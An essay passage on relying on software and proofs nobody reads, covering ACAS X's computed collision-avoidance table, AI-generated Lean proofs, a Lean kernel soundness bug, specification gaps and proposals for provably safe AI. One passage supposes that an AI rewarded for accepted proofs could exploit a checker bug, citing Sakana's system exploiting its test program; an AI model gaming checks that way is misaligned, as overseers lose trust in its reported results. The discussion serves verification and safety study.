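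This gives the team something to measure, but incidents and reversals mostly reveal faults that appear soon after release. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, the programmer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) argues that the effects of bad structure take months or years to appear. In badly structured code, a change in one place breaks something far away, and adding a feature means editing many files and forgetting one. A team could therefore cut its review time, see no rise in incidents, and still be making its software much harder to change.

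Nedelcu thinks this delay also explains why models don't learn to write maintainable code. Reinforcement learning needs a reward soon after each attempt, and nobody has a quick way to measure whether code will be easy to change in three years. Experienced engineers can often spot trouble early, but they learned how by living with their own mistakes. Nedelcu gives no data, and the claim that AI-written projects always decay is too sweeping. But in SlopCodeBench, most programs did become more verbose and worse structured as agents extended them.

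OpenAI's linters are a partial answer, because they detect some kinds of bad structure immediately. But the team developed its rules from people's review comments, cleanup work and bugs users reported. If people stop reading the code, the team may be slower to notice the next bad pattern and write a rule against it.

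## Aircraft collision avoidance: written rules replaced by a computed table

Within months, StrongDM and OpenAI stopped requiring people to read code, and they published little evidence about how often the code failed. Aviation regulators took far longer to make a similar decision. They accepted a table of millions of numbers in place of written rules in a system that keeps airliners from colliding, and much of the evidence is public.

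The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is the last safeguard when air traffic controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. International rules require it on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). TCAS first warns pilots of nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or stop climbing.

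TCAS chooses an advisory in three main steps:

1. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it decides to issue an advisory.
2. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation.
3. It picks the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

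Suppose the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and down is the better direction. Limiting the climb or levelling off would leave less than 400 feet, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough. TCAS would then advise that descent rather than one at 2,500 feet per minute.

### Why the written rules became hard to change

Engineers wrote these steps, and many exceptions to them, in pseudocode, an informal notation that manufacturers then turned into working programs. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, show a sample that includes this test:

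```
IF (ABS(ITF.VMD) LT G.ZTHR) THEN SET ZHIT
```

One rule sets a flag if the projected vertical miss distance is below a threshold. An engineer who knows the abbreviations can follow each line, but predicting what the whole set of rules will do is much harder.

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues write in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) that TCAS contains rules "whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct one part of the logic, the change had unexpected effects on other parts. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013) that version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

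The pseudocode for TCAS was readable, but few people understood it. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a safety conference that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*).

TCAS was still very effective. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But more than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations. About half came when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other.

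TCAS also worked badly when pilots responded unexpectedly. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it advised one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend and hit an aircraft that was descending on TCAS's advice. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it. Engineers later added a fix for this, though Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that had helped design TCAS, thought that making TCAS robust would take a fundamental redesign.

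### How a computer fills the table

The FAA began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X, in 2009. Its engineers write a model of how encounters develop and assign penalties to bad outcomes. A computer then works out which advisory minimizes those penalties in each situation, so the engineers don't write rules for choosing one.

The version that replaces TCAS on airliners describes the situation with five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. The model gives the probability of each possible next situation. It allows for random acceleration by the other aircraft, called the intruder, and for pilots who react quickly, slowly or not at all in the next few seconds.

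The computer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. In an invented example with two states, the aircraft are either at the same altitude or safely apart, and once apart they stay apart. If they are at the same altitude, the chance that they will still be there one step later is 20% without an alert and 2% with one. The penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, weights that Castle used as an illustration.

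| Steps left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of alerting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.03 | Alert |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 | 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0106 | Wait |

The 0.03 in the second row is the best result from the first row. If the aircraft are still at the same altitude after one step, the system will alert then, so it can wait.

With this policy, 20% of encounters lead to an alert and 0.4% to a near collision. Alerting at both steps would reduce near collisions to 0.04%, but every encounter would involve an alert. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.001, the computed policy would be to alert at both steps. People have to choose this one number, which sets how much risk to accept for fewer alerts.

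The real table also delays some alerts when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it may soon become clear which one will be higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

An early version of the table took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop computer and filled 300 MB. By 2015, the table had two parts, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. In flight, the system estimates its situation every second, allowing for sensor errors, and averages the penalties from nearby points. If the penalty is 0.8 for staying silent and 0.1 for levelling off, it advises the pilot to level off. Separate code adjusts the penalties to account for things the table leaves out, such as the ground or an instruction from another aircraft's system.

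### Collision risk and alerts in simulation

Holland and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS after fifteen months of tuning. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For every 1,000 that would have happened without either system, about 36 still happened with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X.

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
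|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | 59% fewer |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Alerts that disrupt the flight path | 28% fewer |
| Advisories that reverse direction | 65% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories that become stronger | 6% more |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports the reduction in all alerts as 50%. The last row shows an increase because ACAS X is designed to start with the mildest advice that should work and strengthen it if necessary.

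The results depended on what the model included. In 2012, the table gave 40% fewer alerts overall but 38% more when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model did not cover such approaches. The developers later made a separate table for those approaches.

These comparisons don't show how much a readability constraint would have reduced performance, because the tests didn't include improved written rules. TCAS was an old design, and such rules might have achieved part of the gain. The 2010 report suggested using computed logic simply to help engineers revise the pseudocode.

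### What engineers read instead of the rules

People now need to be able to read the model and penalties used to compute the table, and the code that looks up the answers. Katz and colleagues note that the published standard gives the ACAS X logic in the programming language Julia, where the TCAS standard used pseudocode. A person can read that code and look up any number in the table, but couldn't understand the system's behaviour by reading millions of numbers.

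Engineers change the system's behaviour by changing a penalty or the model and computing a new table. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, so they didn't have to find and edit the table entries responsible.

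Changing a cost can still have unexpected effects, just as changing a TCAS rule could. The first three versions of ACAS X reduced the total number of alerts but issued more disruptive ones. But engineers can compute and test a new version much sooner than with TCAS, and they went through nine in fifteen months.

Engineers also recovered some understanding of the table by charting its advice for each combination of altitude difference and time left, with the other variables fixed. One chart showed that TCAS always alerted when two level aircraft were due to pass 500 feet apart and that ACAS X didn't. When the table did worse than TCAS, the charts helped engineers see what to change. But each chart shows only a small slice of the table, and experts still had to examine hundreds of encounters individually.

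Pilots have only seconds to act in an emergency, so they don't read the logic. They need simple advice that doesn't keep changing, so ACAS X uses the same set of advisories and cockpit displays as TCAS.

### How the developers won acceptance

The 2010 report warned that certifying computed logic would be different because "it may not be directly comprehensible by an engineer". Regulators would still want simulations and flight tests, but studying the logic would no longer be enough. The safety community would also need confidence in the method that produced it.

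Most of the evidence came from simulation. Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, and Holland and colleagues used it to generate millions of encounters. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

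Average results can hide rare failures, so the developers also tested extreme encounters. They created some by varying speeds and distances by hand, and found others through adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

Flight tests then checked whether the simulations were realistic. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance problems and showed how pilots reacted to the alerts. A nine-month trial across the United States followed and led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft. These flights couldn't measure the collision rate directly because near collisions are too rare.

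Standards bodies in the United States and Europe reviewed the results as the design developed. Their committees included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and controllers. Other organisations ran their own evaluations. The standards bodies then published a joint standard with the required logic and tests. Manufacturers must show that their equipment meets the standard, so they all start from the same table.

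The encounter model is an important part of the trusted base. If it left out a dangerous kind of encounter, the computer could choose bad advice for that case, and simulations based on the same model wouldn't reveal the problem. The recorded encounters and flight tests offered some protection because they didn't come from the model.

### What formal verification found

The FAA also paid for a formal analysis while the design could still change. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it worked:

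1. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds at which following it would prevent a near collision.
2. They used a program that checks mathematical proofs to confirm that the formula was right.
3. They compared the formula with the table's advice at every combination of points.

Each of the 648,591,384,375 combinations needed only simple arithmetic, so the check could cover all of them without anyone understanding why the table contained the numbers it did.

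When pilots took three seconds to respond, the advice passed in 97.7% of cases, including cases in which no advisory could have guaranteed safety. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion cases, the table's advice was potentially unsafe and a safer option existed.

In one encounter, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. If both continued, they would cross altitudes well before they met. The pilot follows the table's instruction not to climb and levels off. About 20 seconds later, the intruder passes almost directly overhead or underneath, within 67 feet vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

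In another case, the table gives no advice even though an intruder is 1,000 feet above, only 150 feet away horizontally, and descending quickly. If the pilot happened to start climbing during the next second, an instruction to descend after that would come too late.

The 2.3% is a share of points in a table, many of which describe situations that rarely occur, so it does not measure how often real encounters would go wrong. The analysis also assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later.

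Other simplifications could hide dangers. The intruder always flew in a straight line and had no collision avoidance system of its own. The check also left out the separate code that adjusts the costs, and it covered only the table's points, not the situations between them. In those situations, the system averages the costs of several points, which can produce advice that differs from the advice at every one of them.

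Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed one of these restrictions by treating an encounter as a game in which the intruder can change its course or vertical speed. They proved under what conditions the other pilot can always avoid it. The intruder's acceleration has to stay within a limit, since no advice can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The proofs identify which advice is safe, but they don't prove that the ACAS X table always gives it.

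### Compressing the table into neural networks

Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers have proposed replacing the table with neural networks that approximate it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested this on simplified public systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

The table for climbing and descending took up 1.22 GB. Nine small networks took up 103 KB and gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The table covered 39 vertical speeds for the intruder, but the networks covered only level flight. The part of the table for level flight would take up about 32 MB, roughly 300 times as much as the networks.

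Even with 94.9% agreement, the other 5.1% could be dangerous. So Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible situations into 653,600 small regions. They used a verification program to work out all the advice the networks could give in each region, then traced where the aircraft could be one second later. They repeated this until they either found a possible near collision or showed that none could occur.

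The results depended on what they assumed about pilots and sensors:

| System and assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Vertical, immediate response close to the advised acceleration | Proved safe |
| Vertical, acceleration up to 5 ft/s² from the assumed values | Proved safe |
| Vertical, acceleration up to 6 ft/s² from them | Not proved |
| Vertical, three-second delay | Near collisions possible |
| Vertical, three-second delay and a limit on reversals | Proved safe |
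| Horizontal, position errors of up to 5% | Not proved |

The method deliberately includes some movements that couldn't happen, so a result of "not proved" doesn't mean that the networks would cause a near collision. It still leaves the guarantee narrow, because real pilots take time to respond and real sensors make errors.

With a three-second delay, the networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. The first ACAS X table had a similar fault. Engineers fixed both faults with similar rules that people can easily read.

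A network is harder to inspect than a table. An engineer can look up the costs that the table stores for a situation and trace how they were calculated from the model. A network's weights don't correspond to particular situations, and retraining the network to fix its advice in one situation could change its advice in others. Verification can partly make up for this, but someone has to choose which properties to check and which pilot behaviour to allow for.

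### Where ACAS X stands

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, is now an international standard, and the FAA and European regulators both have a process for approving it. FlightGlobal reports that European law lets airliners carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. The two systems can coordinate their advice, which matters because TCAS will remain in use for a long time. The compressed networks are still a research proposal, and Katz and colleagues expect systems that use neural networks to need new certification processes.

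In the United States, pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. TCAS worked as designed in that accident, but a version of ACAS X for helicopters could protect them too. The aviation news service AIN (2026) reported in June that accident investigators wanted ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that Congress might require it. In November, lawmakers agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

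### Why aviation could give up readable rules

The task was unusually narrow, with five variables to describe a vertical encounter and fewer than twenty advisories to choose from. This made it possible to compute good advice for the whole range of situations and to compare every point in the table with a proved formula. An ordinary business application has far too many possible states to handle this way.

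Collision avoidance also had a clear specification. People agreed that aircraft shouldn't come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They disagreed more about how many alerts pilots should tolerate, but they could express that choice as a numerical penalty and measure the result.

Much of the evidence for replacing TCAS came from its own operation. During its two decades in service, it broadcast a report each time it issued an advisory, and researchers could collect these reports. The reports showed which alerts were unnecessary, and the designers could use them to replay real encounters and as a standard for the new system to beat.

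Switching to a table also reduced readability less than it might seem, because so few people had understood the old rules. Replacing a well-designed program of a few lines, such as Google's scheduling rule, with a table would reduce readability much more.

These conditions hold less well for new kinds of aircraft, such as drones and air taxis. They move differently from airliners, and there may be too little data to show how they behave near other traffic. Katz and colleagues say designers must then rely on expert judgement to build the encounter model. A computer could still produce a table from that model within minutes, but collecting evidence that the table was safe would take years.

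## Proofs that a computer checks and few people read

The formal analysis of ACAS X depended on a proof checker, a program that tests whether a mathematical proof is valid. A proof checker lets people rely on a proof that nobody has read. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of such proofs, mostly in a language called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Here is a complete theorem:

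```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement. For any natural numbers a and b, if both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, then so does their sum. The last line is the proof, which calls `omega`, a tool for whole-number arithmetic. Lean then does the following:

1. `omega` writes out a much longer proof, in which every step uses a rule of logic, an axiom (a basic assumption) or an earlier theorem.
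2. A small core program checks each step.
3. The core accepts the theorem only if every step is valid and the proof ends at exactly this statement.

Lean's developers call the core the "kernel" (unrelated to GPU kernels). Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean* that only the core is trusted, not the proofs. If `omega` had a bug and wrote a bad proof, the core would reject it. The core would also reject a bad proof from an AI system, however strange or long.

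Mathematicians accepted an unreadable proof of this kind in 2016. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible only up to n = 7,824. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A computer can check it, but it does not explain why the limit is 7,824.

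### What people still have to read

The core can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, so both are part of the trusted base.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but someone might carelessly write it in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. That claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

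Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author had also required c to be smaller than a, the theorem would be true for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release in which a reader checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But some statements depend on many definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines just to state it.

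The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no mistake in the statement made the theorem false, but weaker evidence that no mistake made it too easy to prove.

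### The matrix multiplication exponent

The four-line program for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2026 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October, OpenAI proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is.

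*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes what the Lean proof covers. The paper is 111 pages long, but the file with the formal statement is short and readable. It defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that each count as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the lowest possible exponent for such programs is 9/4 in every number system where the usual rules of arithmetic hold. The tool Comparator can confirm that the proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

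The paper goes slightly further than the formal statement proved in Lean. It also allows division, and it gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions, about half of n^(9/4), for every size of matrix. Division makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove it in most number systems.

Mathematicians quickly set about understanding the October result. OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Before the end of the month, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had each published an explicit algorithm. Pass starts from a trick in OpenAI's proof for multiplying one polynomial, A, by several others, P₁, P₂ and so on:

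1. Combine neighbouring polynomials into P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply each of these c combinations by A.
2. Shift the results and add them up. The middle terms cancel, which leaves AP₁ at one end and AP₍c+1₎ at the other. The remaining products follow from AP₁ one at a time.
3. Use the empty space between the two ends to hold part of one more product.

So c multiplications give c + 2 results, the last of them partial. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as anyone likes to:

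```
3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)
```

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. With c = 1,000 it is 2.251. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. A reader can now see where the number comes from, which a certificate from Lean could never have shown. (The algorithm is useless in practice, because it pays off only for impossibly large matrices.)

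Maier reports two more human proofs that extend the October result to other number systems. One of the teams also showed that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4.

People have had much less time to study the November proof that no other method can beat 9/4 either. The proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. Maier finds the structure clear, but the argument is long and relies on other new papers.

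### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has six facets and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most the number of facets minus the number of dimensions, as it is for the cube.

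In 2010, Francisco Santos found a 43-dimensional counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a polytope's diameter is at most some polynomial in its dimension and number of facets. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, because the textbook form of the method moves along the edges of a polytope.

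OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with a family of polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lean has checked the proof. The definitions of a facet, an edge and a shortest path are old and fairly simple, so an expert should be able to check a formal statement of the result much more easily than one about the Hodge conjecture.

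In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean certificate, without looking at the proof, and could still draw conclusions from it. The textbook simplex method can't always be fast. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version with small random changes is fast, so those changes provably help.

The certificate does not answer some other questions, such as whether small counterexamples exist. An AI system gave Huiberts a figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest polytope in the construction, so the construction is little help with small ones. *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (2026) cites the disproof but still looks for small counterexamples to Hirsch's original question. It rules out all 4,091 of its candidates. One of the smallest would have led to a counterexample in nine dimensions.

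Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results. Kalai ran a public collaboration on the conjecture in 2010 and is delighted with the answer. So people who work on the problem start reading the proof after it has been checked.

### Checked proofs that nobody can use

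Some mathematicians worry that many of these proofs will never get such attention. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call most of the papers in OpenAI's October release "impenetrable". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

Avigad and colleagues also describe what happens when people try to reuse the formal text. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about sphere packing that a group of mathematicians had been working on. The group found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard is still working on a separate formal proof.

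Nobody doubted either theorem, so certainty alone added little. The mathematicians wanted definitions and lemmas they could adapt for the next problem. A readability constraint on proofs makes sense for that purpose, even though the checker doesn't need one.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that mathematicians can borrow ideas from research on how programmers understand code, since a Lean proof is a kind of program.

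### When a check passes and still misleads

The most common problem is a formal statement that is weaker than the claim people associate with it. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

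In December, OpenAI released papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a single counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the papers say there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the check doesn't support the larger claim.

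The written proof and the formal proof can also differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Avigad and colleagues say there is little doubt that the result is correct. But someone who studies the written version to learn why the result is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, and possibly a wrong one. Kim and Lee's translator had the same weakness, since it kept the solver's answer but not necessarily its reasoning.

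Gaps and extra assumptions are easier to find. A person who writes `sorry` in place of a proof tells Lean to skip it for now. Naskrecki's *Introduction to Lean* shows that a simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`. The same list would reveal an axiom that someone had added, such as 2 = 3, from which anything follows, but only if someone runs the command.

Very rarely, the core itself is wrong. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI help, and Lean accepted it.

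de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. The core failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, so a proof could smuggle in a contradiction. The disproof had also passed a second, independent checker called nanoda. That program did check the missing part, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a small example.

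An honest mathematician would be unlikely to trigger this bug, because doing so required bypassing the part of Lean that people normally use. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might well find it, just as Sakana's system found the flaw in its test program. Comparator would not have helped, according to Lean's release note (2026).

People disagree about how much a second checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the main one had missed. De Moura replies that fooling both took two separate bugs, so using two checkers still works if people keep both up to date.

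### Programs that come with proofs

Lean's developers have since added four more checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official core on Lean's main library. Making the code provable therefore didn't slow it down, whereas the GPU kernels that had to pass Volta lost speed.

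The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug would have to affect both compilers to go unnoticed.

Most software needs a less tidy specification than "never accept a contradiction". Slides from the Lean (2026) project give a theorem that, for a file-compression program, compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the size limit is large enough. This is the property users care about most.

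By itself, though, the theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left the file unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or readable by other people's software. Someone has to notice these gaps and add the missing requirements or test for them.

Sorting shows how to look for such gaps. Suppose a specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, and try it on the input 3, 1, 2:

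| Output | In increasing order | Also has the same items as the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | accepted | accepted |
| 1, 2 | accepted | rejected |
| an empty list | accepted | rejected |

The wrong answers in the last two rows show that the specification is weak. A computer can generate and try many such answers, but a person still has to say that they are wrong.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models over 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The problems also differed between languages, so the gap isn't due to the languages alone. On an older Dafny test, where models only had to supply the proof, the best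 result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

In *Verina*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) also had models write the specifications. With one attempt at each of 189 tasks in Lean, the best model wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a successful proof 3.6% of the time. Only 51.0% of its specifications both excluded wrong programs and allowed right ones.

These models are now old, and systems that can write 13 million lines of valid proof would do far better on the proofs. The specifications that models write may not have improved as much. A model can retry a proof thousands of times without help because Lean rejects invalid attempts, but Lean can't check whether a specification describes what the customer wanted.

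Users also need to know which parts of a program the proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from CE Labs, a company that specialises in verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two sides disagree about what counts as verified, but customers would be exposed to the vulnerabilities whichever side is right.

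### Proposals for AI systems that prove their outputs safe

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose applying this approach to powerful AI systems in general. People would write safety requirements, AI systems would produce programs with proofs that they meet those requirements, and computers would refuse to run anything without a valid proof. A small program can check a proof even if finding it took superhuman skill, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that found it. Because it is hard to prove things about neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

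Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would need:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would predict the patient's blood sugar, and the verifier might prove that the daily chance of a dangerous low is below one in a million.

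The main objection is that most real requirements are very hard to state formally. Nobody has a formal definition of "a pretty website", let alone of "don't harm people". Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model of the world it is based on. The insulin proof would not hold for a patient whose body works differently from the model, and such differences are common in biology. Pure mathematics doesn't have this problem, so the successes of 2026 don't show that the proposal would work for medicine or politics.

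The objection is much weaker for narrow requirements. Aviation could define a near collision in feet, and a company like StrongDM could state formally that former employees can't open any of its folders. A proof that its software meets this requirement would be stronger evidence than a satisfaction score of 96%. The proof would still depend on the staff records. If nobody had recorded an employee's departure, the software could let them in and still meet its specification.

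## What aviation standards and European law require

Most developers can decide how far to rely on reading, tests or proofs. The standard DO-178C limits that choice for software in civil aircraft, and the European Union's AI Act limits it for AI systems that the EU considers high-risk. Wang and Barr open their work on readability by mentioning legal mandates for people to audit deployed software, but they don't name a law there. DO-178C comes close to such a mandate, with some important exceptions. The AI Act requires people to be able to oversee a system, which isn't the same as being able to read it.

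### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

The standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly, and although it isn't a law, manufacturers rarely use anything else. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software that can't affect safety.

Developers start from high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do at its boundary with the rest of the system, according to George Romanski of the certification company Verocel (*George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Electronic Design). Engineers refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to write the code from directly.

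Here is an invented example. A high-level requirement is to warn the crew if cabin pressure falls too low. The low-level requirement is to turn on the warning once three readings in a row show a cabin altitude above 10,000 feet. The code might be:

```c
if (cabin_altitude > 10000) {
    count = count + 1;
} else {
    count = 0;
}
warning = (count >= 3);
```

At levels A to C, developers must show that the source code follows its low-level requirements and that each part traces back to one. If the code also silenced the warning during maintenance and no requirement covered this, they would have to remove that part or justify it with a new requirement. This rule would be useful for model-written code, because models often fill in details nobody asked for.

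The developers must also check the code for errors such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. The example may have this fault, because `count` keeps rising while the pressure stays low. If the computer stores `count` as a signed 16-bit number and takes ten readings a second, it will pass the limit of 32,767 after about 55 minutes. `count` would then typically become negative, and the warning would switch off. A careful reader might notice this fault, which a short test would miss.

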